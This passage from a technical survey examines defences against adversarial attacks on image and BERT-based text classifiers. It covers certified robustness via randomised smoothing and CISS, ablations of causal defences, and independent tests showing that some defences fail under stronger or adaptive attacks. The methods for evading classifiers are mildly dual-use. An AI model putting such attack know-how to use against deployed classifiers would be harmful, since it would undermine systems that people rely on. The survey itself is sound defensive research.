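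The most direct link to robustness comes from Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*. Their main aim is better explanations, such as telling a rejected loan applicant what would have to change. During training, a gradient search moves examples towards another class. Training pulls the finished counterfactuals towards real examples of that class, and uses unfinished ones as adversarial examples:

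loss = classification loss + λ₁ · (gap between counterfactuals and real examples) + λ₂ · (loss on unfinished counterfactuals) + λ₃ · (penalty that keeps training stable)

Altmeyer and colleagues report that counterfactuals became up to 90% less implausible and that robustness to adversarial examples improved throughout their experiments. As with the causal training objectives, the trained model is an ordinary classifier with no counterfactual test for an attacker to evade, so standard white-box attacks apply to it. But the term weighted by λ₂ is a form of adversarial training, so it would probably improve robustness over ordinary training even if the finished counterfactuals contributed nothing.

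## Proofs of robustness for text classifiers

The robustness figures for defences such as CiiV and CausalDiff were measured against particular attacks, so a better attack could lower them. A certificate is a proof that holds against every attack within its stated limits, including adaptive ones.

*Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2022) introduced CISS (causal intervention by semantic smoothing), the main certified defence with a causal rationale. CISS protects text classifiers against attackers who replace words with synonyms. It builds on randomised smoothing, which appeared earlier as an uncertified baseline for CiiV.

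### Randomised smoothing

To classify a picture x, randomised smoothing makes many copies, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, runs an ordinary classifier f on all of them and returns the most common answer. Suppose f gives the most common class with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the answer stays the same for every perturbation with an l2 norm below

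R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point with a fraction p of the area under a standard bell curve to its left. With two classes, the formula reduces to σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

For example, suppose σ is 0.5 and f labels 90% of the noisy copies "ship" and 10% "truck". Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, so R is 0.64. This radius covers the usual l2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10, but not an l-infinity budget of 8/255, which allows l2 distances of up to 1.74.

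The proof considers the worst classifier that still labels 90% of the noisy copies "ship". A perturbation δ shifts the whole cloud of copies, and the classifier that loses the most "ship" answers has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. Its share of "ship" answers falls to

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ )

This is 61% for a perturbation of size 0.5, so the prediction is still "ship". The figure falls to 50% at size 0.64. Every other classifier does at least as well. The proof assumes nothing about how f works, so it applies to networks of any size.

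Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of the input and used a lower bound that leaves at most a 0.1% chance that a certificate is wrong. On ImageNet, they certified correct answers at a radius of 0.5 for 49% of pictures, with a network that classified 67% of clean pictures correctly.

### A causal graph for film reviews

In CISS's causal graph, a text X affects its label Y through its content C, and a confounder N, such as the writer's style, affects both text and label. Zhao and colleagues give the example of professional film critics, who use more jargon and judge films more harshly than other reviewers. A classifier may learn to associate jargon with negative reviews, and an attacker can then disguise a positive review by adding jargon.

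To remove the confounding, Zhao and colleagues want to average over the possible styles n:

P(Y | do(X)) = ∫ P(Y | X, n) · P(n) dn

This is the same adjustment as for the ships and trucks, but review datasets don't record the confounder n, the writer's style. Zhao and colleagues assume that n is Gaussian noise and use a classifier's output on x + n in place of P(Y | X, n). Averaging these outputs over n is randomised smoothing, which they interpret as an estimate of the text's causal effect on the label.

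Gaussian noise can't be added to words, so CISS uses an encoder s to turn the text x into a list of numbers in a "semantic space" and adds the noise there. BERT, a pretrained language model, then classifies the noisy versions of s(x).

### From a latent radius to a guarantee about words

Smoothing gives a radius R in the semantic space, but an attacker changes words. CISS therefore also needs a limit on how far the permitted substitutions can move s(x). It gets one from interval bound propagation (IBP), which replaces each word with a range of numbers that covers all its listed synonyms and passes these ranges through the encoder. The result is a lower limit lᵢ and an upper limit uᵢ for each number sᵢ in the list. No permitted text can lie farther from the original than

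R̂ = √( Σ max(uᵢ − sᵢ, sᵢ − lᵢ)² )

The certificate holds if R̂ is no larger than R. Suppose the semantic space has two dimensions, and substitutions can move the text by at most 0.3 in one and 0.4 in the other. Then R̂ is 0.5. With σ at 1, CISS can certify the text if at least 69.1% of the noisy versions get the same label, because Φ⁻¹(0.691) is 0.5. The certificate covers every combination of substitutions, which is about 95 trillion versions for a review with 20 replaceable words and five options for each.

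The limits from IBP become too loose to be useful in a deep network such as BERT. CISS therefore applies IBP only to its shallow encoder and relies on smoothing for the rest. In training, it adds a penalty to the usual cross-entropy loss:

γ · max(0, R̂ − R + m)

The penalty moves the permitted versions of a text closer together in the semantic space and makes the classifier more tolerant of noise, until R exceeds R̂ by the margin m.

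### Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

Zhao and colleagues tested CISS on Yelp and IMDB reviews, which the classifier labels as positive or negative. They compared it with IBP applied to a shallow network and with SAFER, which smooths the classifier by randomly swapping words for synonyms. The attack, ASCC, searches for the most harmful combination of permitted synonyms. All figures are percentages.

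| Method | YELP, certified | YELP, attacked | IMDB, certified | IMDB, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, no defence | – | 50.09 | – | 5.68 |
| IBP | 83.81 | 84.45 | 68.60 | 74.80 |
| SAFER | 80.63 | 80.63 | 69.20 | 69.20 |
| CISS | 90.58 | 91.72 | 76.45 | 78.29 |

Apart from a small sampling error, CISS's accuracy against the best possible attack with these synonyms must lie between 90.58% and 91.72% on YELP, and between 76.45% and 78.29% on IMDB. CiiV and CausalDiff have only an upper bound on their accuracy against the best possible attack.

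CISS's lead over its rivals is less certain. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023) re-ran CISS while developing a competing certificate, *Text-CRS*. With BERT, SAFER had higher certified accuracy than CISS in eight of nine combinations of dataset and noise level. But the comparison may favour SAFER, because Zhao and colleagues count a text only if the certificate covers every listed synonym of every word, while the definition in Text-CRS sets no minimum radius. Zhang and colleagues also write that Text-CRS beats CISS in all settings, although their results show CISS ahead on IMDB at the highest noise level, by 84.0% to 78.8%.

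Zhang and colleagues also tested CISS on texts that had already fooled an undefended model. On IMDB, CISS classified only 25% to 33% of them correctly, depending on the attack, compared with 71% to 84% for SAFER. They don't explain this result. CISS did far better on their other two datasets, and in the same evaluation it certified over 80% of clean IMDB reviews, so that run may have been faulty.

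### Whether the proof needs the causal graph

CISS's certificates would hold even if its causal graph were wrong. The smoothing theorem shows that every point within R of s(x) gets the same label, and IBP shows that every permitted text lies within R̂ of s(x). If R̂ is no larger than R, all permitted texts get the same label. The proof doesn't depend on style, content or confounding, so it would work equally well for an encoder that recorded only jargon.

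The graph is probably wrong for these datasets. The labels in IMDB come from reviewers' star ratings, so a reviewer's opinion causes both the text and the label. Rewriting the review afterwards doesn't change the rating, so P(Y | do(X)) is P(Y), as it was for the photographed vehicles.

Averaging over noise also probably does not remove confounding. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) presents CISS as a way of learning P(Y | do(X)). But a confounder has to affect both text and label, and CISS's noise comes from a random number generator that affects neither. The classifier still learns how often each label goes with each region of the semantic space in the training data, including any correlation between labels and jargon, and averaging over the noise only smooths these frequencies.

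Suppose one coordinate of the semantic space is −3 for reviews full of jargon and +3 for plain ones, and σ is 1. The noise moves a review across zero in about one of every 740 draws, so the smoothed classifier can keep using jargon. If the synonym table lets an attacker swap jargon for plain words, R̂ is at least 6, and the training penalty pushes the two groups of reviews closer together. Otherwise, the classifier can still rely on jargon. The protection therefore depends on the synonym table, which requires no causal graph.

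Under the causal account, CISS removes the influence of style, so it should also resist changes of style that were absent from training. The theorem doesn't cover such changes. Zhao and colleagues tested this prediction by combining word substitutions with paraphrasing. CISS classified 80.7% of YELP reviews and 74.4% of IMDB reviews correctly, about seven points more than IBP on both, but it was already more accurate than IBP under substitutions alone. Adding paraphrases lowered the accuracy of both CISS and IBP by about 11 points on YELP. On IMDB, accuracy fell by 3.9 points for CISS, 7.1 for IBP and 2.8 for SAFER. So CISS didn't consistently withstand the new kind of attack better than methods without a causal rationale.

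### What the certificate leaves out

CISS's certificate covers only the synonyms in its table, which lists words with similar embeddings (numerical representations of words). The proof does not cover an attacker who uses a word outside the table, inserts or deletes a word, changes the word order or paraphrases the sentence. The only evidence on paraphrases is the test results above, which come from an attack that was not designed for CISS, so an adaptive attacker might do more damage.

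A certificate also doesn't show that the label is right. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* that a system can certify a text that somebody has already attacked. If an attacker adds a sentence that makes the classifier label a positive review "negative", CISS may certify that no synonym substitution would change that label. Researchers can leave such cases out of certified accuracy because they know the true labels, but a deployed system doesn't know them. Cullen and colleagues add that certificates can help attackers by showing them where not to search.

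Sampling makes certification slow. CISS uses 30,000 noisy versions of each text, and Zhao and colleagues say that certifying the 25,000 IMDB test reviews took about 12 hours on one graphics card. That would require about 17,000 runs of the classifier per second, which seems too fast for BERT on full reviews, so certification may take longer than reported. When Zhao and colleagues used only 300 versions, certified accuracy on IMDB fell by just 1.2 points, but they also raised the permitted chance of a wrong certificate from 0.1% to 5% per text.

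The proof applies to an ideal classifier that averages over all possible noise, whereas a real system averages over a sample. Cohen and colleagues point out that a perturbation within the certified radius can make the vote so close that the system often gives no answer. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) constructs a simple classifier for which rounding in computer arithmetic leads to false certificates, and proposes a corrected procedure.

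### Certified defences since CISS

Little causal work on certificates has appeared since 2022. The one clear successor to CISS seems to be GLEAN, a defence for images that Qiao, Yin and colleagues (2024) describe in *Certified Causal Defense with Generalizable Robustness*. It trains an encoder on data from several sources and favours features whose relation to the label is the same in all of them. The encoder never increases the distance between two images, so a radius certified in its latent space also holds in pixel space.

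In one of GLEAN's tests, the colour of a handwritten digit predicts its class in training, but the test set reverses this relation. GLEAN certified 53.2% of the test pictures at an l2 radius of 0.25, while the best of four non-causal methods certified 10.5%. Most of this lead arose because the other methods had learned to classify by colour, not because GLEAN resisted attacks better. Even at a radius of zero, where there is no attack, they classified at most 27.2% of the pictures correctly in a task with two classes.

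Removing the term that favours stable features made GLEAN clearly worse, so the causal idea helps when correlations change between training and use. The certificate doesn't depend on the causal idea. Under GLEAN's theorem about different data sources, two pictures with the same latent representation get the same answer and the same radius, which is true of any encoder.

Most of the progress on text has come from methods without a causal graph, and several of them cover more kinds of change than CISS does. Text-CRS uses a different type of noise for each kind of change and certified about 91% of IMDB reviews against insertions, deletions or reordering. But the guarantees can be narrow. A deletion radius of 2, for example, only covers attacks that remove at most two words.

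*RS-Del* (2023) covers insertions, deletions and substitutions with a single proof. It makes many copies of a sequence, deletes each element at random with probability p, and chooses the label that most copies receive. Suppose p is 0.9 and 95% of the copies get the same label, and an attacker then replaces five words. All five replacements are deleted from 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the copies, so the attacker can influence at most 41%. The label therefore keeps at least 54% of the vote. With six replacements the guaranteed share falls to 48%, which is not a majority, so the proof covers at most five. *CERT-ED* (2024) derives a similar guarantee for text classification, and *CluCERT* (2025) applies smoothing to large language models by masking words and filling in similar ones.

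These methods still need many samples. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) avoids sampling by limiting how much a single edit can change a convolutional network's output. Its method certifies a text in one run of the network, about 10,000 times faster than earlier approaches. On AG-News, a dataset of news articles on four topics, it certified 38.80% of texts against one edit and 13.93% against two.

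## Experiments that isolate the causal component

Unlike CISS, most causal defences have no proof, so testing whether their causal component matters requires changing only that component. This is easy with CausalAdv, because removing its style term leaves ordinary adversarial training, and the difference is about two points under AutoAttack. The causal component is harder to isolate in CiiV, CausalDiff and deep CAMA, which combine a causal idea with masks, noise, purification or test-time tuning. All three papers include tests on synthetic data with known causes, and CiiV and CausalDiff also report ablations on real images, which remove one component and measure the drop in performance.

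### Shapes and coloured blocks

To test CiiV, Tang and colleagues made 12,000 pictures of triangles, squares and circles. The shape determines the label. Each picture also contains coloured blocks four pixels wide, and one colour is more likely than the others in each class. In a triangle picture, for example, each block has an 80% chance of being blue and a 10% chance each of being green or red. The colours don't cause the label, but they predict it well. If a picture had five blocks, guessing the class from the most common colour would be right about 96% of the time.

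Tang and colleagues used PGD to attack one network trained with CiiV and one trained without it. Against the ordinary network, PGD mostly changed the colours, turning the blocks in pictures of triangles green and whole pictures of squares red, and barely changed the shapes. Against the CiiV network, it left most of the colours alone and altered the shapes. So CiiV did make the network rely less on colour and more on shape, as its designers had predicted.

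This doesn't show that CiiV made the network harder to fool. The perturbation budget was 128/255, sixteen times the usual one, and Tang and colleagues chose it so that every attack would succeed. A change that large can turn both a black shape and its white background mid-grey, which erases the shape. By their own definition this is poisoning, since it changes what the picture means. They don't report robust accuracy on these pictures at a smaller budget.

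The pictures also closely fit CiiV's assumptions. The misleading feature is small and local while the causal one is large, so any method that blurs or breaks up small patches should rely on shapes. A better test would reverse the sizes, with tiny shapes on a large coloured background. CiiV should still rely on the shapes if it finds causes, but switch to the background if it only finds large features.

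### Hidden factors with known values

For CausalDiff's toy data, Zhang and colleagues drew eight label-causing numbers, s, and eight other numbers, z, for each of 2,000 samples. Samples whose weighted sum of s was above the median went in one class and the rest in the other. The classifier received only x, a random mixture of all sixteen numbers.

They compared four models under a 100-step PGD attack:

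- An ordinary network had the best clean accuracy but fell to 0% at a budget of 1.2.
- A generative classifier had the worst clean accuracy, which then declined only slowly.
- A causal model with a single hidden factor for both x and the label kept 61.4% at a budget of 6.4, the largest they report.
- A causal model that separated s from z kept 71.8% at the same budget.

Separating the factors therefore added 10.4 points. The model that didn't separate them already had most of the advantage over the ordinary network, so most of that advantage came from modelling how the data arise.

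The ordinary network's collapse under attack is a problem for the causal diagnosis, because its vulnerability probably didn't come from a confounder. In these data z is independent of s, so no non-causal factor correlates with the label, apart from chance patterns in a small sample.

The budget of 6.4 also looks too large for the reported accuracies to be right. Zhang and colleagues don't give the scale of the random mixture, but suppose its weights come from a standard normal distribution. Moving the median sample's causes just across the class boundary would then change each value of x by at most about 2, and moving them equally far beyond it would change each by at most about 4. An attacker with a budget of 6.4 could therefore turn most samples into ones that the other class's causes would have produced. A classifier that is accurate on clean data would assign those to the other class,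 so its robust accuracy should be well below 50%. Either the weights were much larger than assumed here or PGD missed many adversarial examples.

The generative classifier's results are another reason to doubt the attack. Zhang and colleagues estimate that an l-infinity perturbation of about 0.24 is enough to flip its correct answers, the smallest margin of the four models. Its accuracy should therefore have collapsed at much larger budgets, but it hardly fell. They could settle this without PGD, because they know exactly how the data are generated and can calculate the smallest change to the causes that would reverse each label.

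### A deliberately wrong graph

In experiments on deep CAMA, Zhang and colleagues varied the causal graph. They generated 1,000 synthetic measurements, trained on 450 and tested on 500. The label has five classes and ten observed effects. Five other variables, called co-parents, also influence those effects but not the label, as the recorded camera exposure did in the earlier example.

They then gave deep CAMA a wrong graph by listing some effects as co-parents. Accuracy fell, but the model still did better than an ordinary network when the errors were mild. In a harsher test, they swapped effects with co-parents. One swap made little difference, but robustness became much worse with more swaps.

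This is the most direct of the three synthetic tests, because the model and training method stay the same and only the graph changes. Part of the loss has a simpler explanation, though. Deep CAMA scores each label by how well it explains the effects, but it takes the co-parents as given. Moving an effect to the list of co-parents therefore discards evidence about the label. Suppose each of the ten effects favours the right label over one rival by 0.5 in log-probability. Together they give the right label a probability of 99.3%. If four of them are treated as co-parents, the probability falls to 95.3%, even without any manipulation. Deleting the same four effects from the data would show how much of the damage comes from lost information and how much from the false causal claim.

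All three synthetic sets come from the graph that the defence assumes. Good results on them show that a method can work when its assumptions are true, but they are no evidence that photographs satisfy those assumptions.

### CiiV without its causal loss

In their CIFAR-100 ablation, Tang and colleagues train a network with CiiV's masks and exposure noise but without the causal loss. The table also includes randomised smoothing, which has no causal rationale. All figures are percentages, and AutoAttack uses the l-infinity norm.

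| Training | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 74.53 | 0.00 |
| Randomised smoothing | 54.63 | 18.50 |
| Masks and noise only | 61.88 | 18.32 |
| With causal loss, starting weight 0.01 | 59.85 | 20.85 |
| With causal loss, starting weight 0.1 (default) | 58.88 | 23.05 |
| With causal loss, starting weight 1 | 55.26 | 25.02 |

At its default weight, the causal loss raises accuracy under attack by 4.7 points and lowers it on clean images by 3.0 points. Masks and noise alone provide about four fifths of the measured robustness, roughly as much as randomised smoothing provides.

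Increasing the weight on the causal loss continues to raise robustness and lower clean accuracy, as many regularisers do. Adding noise has a similar effect with the causal loss unchanged. On CIFAR-10, widening the exposure noise from 0.9 to 1.2 raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 43.23% to 46.33% and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.4 points. The datasets differ, so the gains aren't directly comparable, but for a given gain in robustness, more noise seems to reduce clean accuracy no more than the causal loss does.

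Tang and colleagues argue that the masks-only version already approximates CiiV, because training on many masks discourages fragile patterns. If so, the ablation underestimates the causal contribution. But the causal account would then also be consistent with the extra loss adding nothing, so the experiment is a weak test of that account.

### CausalDiff without each of its parts

CausalDiff purifies an image and then infers its causal factors. Zhang and colleagues removed each step in turn. The percentages below are for CIFAR-10, with AutoAttack at 8/255 in the l-infinity norm. The "survival" column gives the share of correctly classified clean images that the model still classifies correctly under attack.

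| Version | Clean | AutoAttack | Survival | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 90.23 | 83.01 | 92.0 | 4.97 |
| Without causal inference | 83.20 | 74.61 | 89.7 | 0.29 |
| Without purification | 91.21 | 69.14 | 75.8 | 4.62 |

Removing causal inference lowers accuracy by 8.4 points under attack and by 7.0 points on clean pictures. Survival falls by only 2.3 points, which is within the sampling error for 512 pictures. So causal inference helps here mostly by classifying purified pictures better, whether or not they were attacked. The version without it uses an ordinary classifier to label the purified pictures. Training that classifier on purified pictures might close much of the gap while keeping the running time at about a seventeenth of the full system's.

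A non-causal change to the purification method made a bigger difference. Zhang and colleagues ran an existing purification method with the same type of diffusion model, and it scored 53.32%. Their own purification alone scored 74.61%, an improvement they attribute to using only light noise.

A test that better isolates the causal idea is to switch off the penalty that keeps the label-causing factors S independent of the remaining factors Z, because this leaves the model's structure, randomness and running time unchanged. Without purification, accuracy under AutoAttack was 65.04% with the penalty off and 69.14% with it on. If both tests used 512 images, the difference is 21 images, or about 1.4 standard errors when we treat the samples as independent. The penalty may well help, but the difference could also be due to chance.

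The ablation also suggests that the white-box StAdv attack, which shifts pixels in space, probably failed for technical reasons. Without purification, the classifier's accuracy is 91.21% both on clean pictures and under StAdv. Yet the same attack reduced adversarially trained networks to about 5% accuracy, and the classifier's own encoder has 0% accuracy under AutoAttack.

### A control with equal cost and randomness

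An ablation shows that a component matters under the attack used, but not why. Suppose a classifier has adversarial examples for 60% of test images and an attack finds all of them, so robust accuracy is 40%. A new component that removes none of these examples but makes the attack miss a third of them would raise measured robust accuracy to 60%.

Effects of this size do occur. DiffPure's accuracy fell from about 81% under BPDA to 47% under PGD with EOT, a stronger attack. An ablation using BPDA would have overstated how much robustness purification provides.

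Randomness alone can raise scores. *Purify++* (2023) describes an extreme case in which a diffusion model adds noise to a picture and removes it again, both deterministically. This restores the attacked picture exactly, so the attack remains. Making only the noising step random improved measured robustness. In *ADBM*'s tests of DiffPure, a sampler that adds fresh noise at each step scored 45.83%, while DDIM, which normally adds none, scored 41.21%. This 4.6-point gap is about as large as the gain from CiiV's causal loss or CausalDiff's independence penalty.

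A fair control would replace the causal component with a non-causal one instead of just deleting it. Both versions should use the same network, number of random draws, amount of computation and tuning effort. The usual design, which Kim and colleagues also followed, only compares training with and without the causal term. That comparison measures what the term adds, but a different regulariser might have added as much.

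For CiiV the control would be easy to build. In the second version of the paper, the causal loss compares the network's features f under two masks, r₁ and r₂:

‖ α₂ · f(x, r₁) − α₁ · f(x, r₂) ‖

α is the share of the picture that a mask keeps. The causal argument enters through α, because Tang and colleagues assume that a causal feature's effect grows in proportion to the visible share of the picture. Setting every α to 1 gives a plain consistency loss with the same masks, noise and compute. If this plain loss worked equally well, the benefit would come from consistency, which needs no causal graph. The two losses may be almost identical in practice. With one of the mask designs Tang and colleagues tried, a central mask keeps about 97% of a CIFAR picture and a mask centred near a corner keeps about 91%, so the weights differ by only 6%.

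For CausalDiff, one could split the hidden factors into two groups at random, or replace the independence penalty with a general penalty on the size of the factors. For CausalAdv, the second classifier could use a random part of the representation instead of the supposed style.

An evaluator should design the attacks as carefully as the control, with a separate adaptive attack for each version, full gradients where possible, and equal numbers of steps and random draws. It would also help to test each version on the perturbations made for the other. If perturbations made for the control often fool the causal version on images where the attack designed for it failed, that attack was too weak.

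### Robust networks that rely on backgrounds

A fair control would measure only robustness, but the causal diagnosis also predicts that a more robust network relies less on features that merely correlate with the label. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) tested that prediction in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* and often found the opposite. They name the CausalAdv and deep CAMA papers among those whose view they dispute.

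The explanation starts from a linear model, where the effect of an attack depends on how the weights are spread across features. Suppose a causal feature and a correlated non-causal one predict the outcome equally well. A model can put a weight of 1 on the causal feature or 0.5 on each. An l2 attacker with budget ε can move the output by ε if the model uses only the causal feature, but by only 0.71ε if it uses both, because the attacker has to divide the budget between them. Adversarial training against l2 attacks therefore favours using the non-causal feature as well. An l-infinity attacker can change both features by the full ε, so the output moves by ε either way. Training against l-infinity attacks favours using the non-causal feature only when it is larger in scale than the causal one.

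Moayeri and colleagues then compared ordinary networks with twenty adversarially trained ones, ten trained with l2 attacks and ten with l-infinity attacks. On WaterBirds, where most birds appear over matching backgrounds, all ten l2-trained networks and six of the l-infinity-trained networks lost more accuracy than the ordinary ones when the background was misleading. On another test with swapped backgrounds, nine l2-trained and five l-infinity-trained networks did. This is strong evidence that l2 training increases reliance on backgrounds, but the l-infinity results are close to an even split. Most causal defences report their main results in the l-infinity norm.

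In another experiment, Moayeri and colleagues added a non-causal feature to CIFAR-10. They gave most pictures from five of the classes a slight red tint and most from the other five a slight green one. The more reliably the tint indicated which group of classes a picture belonged to, the more accurate the network was under attack on test pictures with the same tints. Accuracy on clean pictures also rose, but the gain under attack was up to four times as large. They call the example contrived and accept that the features they studied may differ from those that other researchers blame for adversarial examples. The result still refutes the general claim that relying on a non-causal feature makes a network easier to attack.

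Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, show that training on adversarially perturbed data can also reduce a classifier's reliance on a non-causal feature. They studied linear classifiers on artificial data with one causal and one non-causal feature. They trained a classifier, used it to perturb the training data and trained a second classifier on the perturbed data. When the non-causal feature was moderately reliable, l-infinity perturbations made the second classifier rely on it less. When the non-causal feature was very reliable, this happened only if the causal feature separated the classes more clearly. Standard adversarial training gave similar results on the same kind of data.

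Adversarial training can make a network rely more or less on causes, depending on the norm, the strength of the correlation and how easy each feature is to learn. A designer who wants to show that a defence works by making a network more causal has to measure that change separately. Luo and colleagues came close to doing this with their heat maps, but used them to compare two non-causal training methods.

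### Comparing learned factors with known causes

CausalDiff and deep CAMA are meant to represent the causes themselves, not only to change which features a network uses. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, tested whether methods of this general kind can find causes that the experimenter already knows. Their apparatus is a tunnel with a coloured light at one end, two rotating polarising filters and a camera. Five settings control what the camera records: the brightness of the red, green and blue light, and the angles of the two filters.

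None of the three methods tested, each from a different family, consistently recovered the five settings. One method received 60,000 pictures, including sets in which the experimenters had intervened on each setting in turn. On a scale where 1 means perfect recovery, it scored 0.89 on simulated pictures but only 0.29 on real ones. It also produced very different causal graphs when restarted from different random values. The pictures did contain the information, because a simple network trained with the true settings as labels could recover them reliably.

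Gamella and colleagues did not test any adversarial defence. CausalDiff's task is easier than theirs in that CausalDiff needs to separate only two groups of factors and has class labels to help. But its training data include no interventions, and photographs are far more complicated than pictures of a light.

The CausalDiff paper's evidence on natural images is mostly visual. Zhang and colleagues plotted S and Z for 5,000 correctly classified test images, and only S clustered by class. But training makes S predict the label, so S would cluster this way even if it encoded background features, such as the water behind a ship. They also note that aeroplanes lie near birds and trucks near cars, which they take as a sign that S matches common sense. Those pairs have similar shapes, but they also have similar backgrounds, with sky behind aeroplanes and birds and road behind trucks and cars.

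A dataset that labels object and background separately, such as WaterBirds, could distinguish the two explanations. After training CausalDiff on it, a researcher could train a simple classifier to predict the background from S alone, using test pictures in which birds and backgrounds are independent. If the classifier did much better than chance, S would contain the shortcut that CausalDiff is supposed to keep out.

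## Tests by researchers who did not design the defence

Designers have little reason to keep looking for a better attack once their defence looks robust, so tests by other people deserve extra weight. Few such tests exist for causal defences, and most are single rows in the results tables of rival papers, like the figures for CiiV from Hua and colleagues. The thorough adaptive tests are of closely related defences, mainly generative classifiers and diffusion purifiers.

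### A rival's figures for earlier causal defences

The CausalDiff paper compares its method with CausalAdv, deep CAMA and DICE, a causal form of adversarial training that Ren and colleagues published in 2022. Zhang and colleagues give these percentages for CIFAR-10, at the same budgets as for CausalDiff itself:

| Defence | Clean | AutoAttack, l-infinity | AutoAttack, l2 | StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
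| CausalAdv-T | 83.71 | 8.76 | 21.95 | 75.60 |
| CausalAdv-M | 70.22 | 24.36 | 49.10 | 48.60 |
| DICE | 82.85 | 37.51 | 41.58 | 82.46 |
| Deep CAMA | 32.19 | 3.38 | 5.53 | 27.54 |

The CausalAdv paper had reported 54.09% for CausalAdv-T and 51.56% for CausalAdv-M under l-infinity AutoAttack. If the new figures are right, both versions are much worse than plain adversarial training, and CausalAdv-T gives a network almost no protection.

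A stronger attack seems unlikely to explain this drop in robustness, though it is the usual reason for one this large. Zimmermann and colleagues, for example, describe a defence with 32.32% accuracy under the original PGD attack, 8.16% under Auto-PGD and 0.71% under FAB. Both sets of figures for CausalAdv, however, come from AutoAttack, which has no settings to tune. The CausalDiff group also seems to have run AutoAttack correctly, since they measured 84.77% for the l2 adversarial training of Wang, Pang and colleagues, almost the same as the published 84.86%.

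The networks themselves probably differed. The CausalDiff paper doesn't say whether its CausalAdv networks came from the original designers or from a reimplementation, but the clean accuracy of CausalAdv-M suggests a faulty reimplementation. At 70.22%, it is ten points below the CausalAdv paper's lowest figure for a ResNet-18. CausalAdv-T is TRADES with a style term added, and TRADES alone reaches 53.08% robust accuracy on RobustBench. To explain the CausalDiff result, the style term would have to lower that by about 44 points, but in the designers' own tests, giving the term too much weight lowered accuracy by only one or two.

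The causal defences seem to have had a different test set, perhaps the full 10,000 test pictures, from the four non-causal adversarially trained networks in the same comparison. All sixteen percentages for the non-causal networks correspond to whole numbers of pictures out of 512, but only one of the sixteen in the table above does. If the causal defences were tested on all 10,000 pictures, sampling error is at most half a point and chance can't explain their low scores, but the two groups of figures may not come from the same evaluation.

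The StAdv results suggest the same thing. StAdv reduced the four non-causal networks to between 3% and 5% accuracy but lowered DICE's accuracy by only 0.4 points. Such strong resistance is hard to believe, because DICE is also a form of adversarial training and is less robust than most of those networks under AutoAttack. The attack may have had different settings for the causal defences or failed on them.

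None of this requires bad faith, since people usually spend much less time tuning the methods they compare against than tuning their own. But checking a reimplementation isn't hard. Before testing diffusion purifiers designed by other groups, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, ran their copies on the data and classifiers of the original papers. On 256 ImageNet pictures, one purifier scored 69.5% against a published 74.5%, and another 72.3% against 70.3%. Both differences are within sampling error. The same check on CausalAdv-T would have shown a gap of 45 points.

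The CausalDiff paper is therefore poor evidence against CausalAdv, but it doesn't confirm CausalAdv's gain of about two points over ordinary adversarial training either. Running AutoAttack on the original designers' weights would show whether that gain is real.

The figures for deep CAMA are easier to believe, because its own designers wrote that classifiers of this type get fewer than half of clean CIFAR-10 pictures right. Zhao, Pisu and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Adversarial Ensemble with Causal (Feature Interaction) Interpretations for Image Classification*, also measured clean accuracy below 50% on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In the CausalDiff comparison, deep CAMA classifies few pictures correctly, and only about a tenth of those are still classified correctly under AutoAttack. It isn't clear whether the CausalDiff group tuned deep CAMA on the attacked pictures, which had raised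 its accuracy in the original tests.

Zhang and colleagues conjectured that deep CAMA would become more robust with a better generative model of natural pictures. Zhao and colleagues instead built a similar generative classifier and fed it features from a pretrained VGG network, an older kind of image classifier, as well as the picture itself. This solved the problem of low accuracy on unattacked pictures.

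The evidence for its robustness is weaker. PGD with an l2 budget of 0.1, a fifth of the usual size, lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 50%. FGSM lowered accuracy by less than ten percentage points at budgets of up to 0.2, although a budget of 0.2 normally allows it to change every colour value by 51 brightness levels. Such a small drop suggests gradient masking, and Zhao and colleagues ran no other attacks.

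### Breaking a generative classifier

Zhao and colleagues' most robust baseline was an earlier generative classifier from *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* (2018), by Li and colleagues. Li later helped to design deep CAMA. When Li and colleagues attacked the earlier classifier with C&W on MNIST, many of the successful adversarial examples looked ambiguous to people too, as one would hope if the classifier had learned what digits look like. Pictures of a 4, for instance, had become more like a 9.

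In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues reduced its accuracy to below 5% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, at the standard budgets of 0.3 and 8/255.

The classifier considers each class in turn. An encoder proposes ten random lists of hidden features, η, that might describe the picture if it belonged to that class. One decoder turns η back into a picture and another turns it into a label. Each draw gets a score with four terms:

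score = − (reconstruction error) − (label loss) + log p(η) − log q(η)

Here p is the prior distribution of η and q is the distribution from which the encoder drew it. The classifier combines the ten scores for each class and picks the class with the highest combined score. For CIFAR-10, it takes features from a pretrained VGG network as input. A separate detector rejects a picture if its class probabilities are unusual for the predicted class.

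One warning sign in the original tests was that accuracy on MNIST stayed above zero even with a perturbation budget of 0.5, which is enough to erase the digit completely.

Tramèr and colleagues first tried more PGD steps and more random draws, without success. They then tried random perturbations, and accuracy on MNIST fell below 50% after a few thousand attempts. The perturbations themselves contributed little to this drop. The scores varied so much from draw to draw that the classifier mislabelled an unmodified test image 5% to 10% of the time, so anyone could cause an error by submitting the same image repeatedly.

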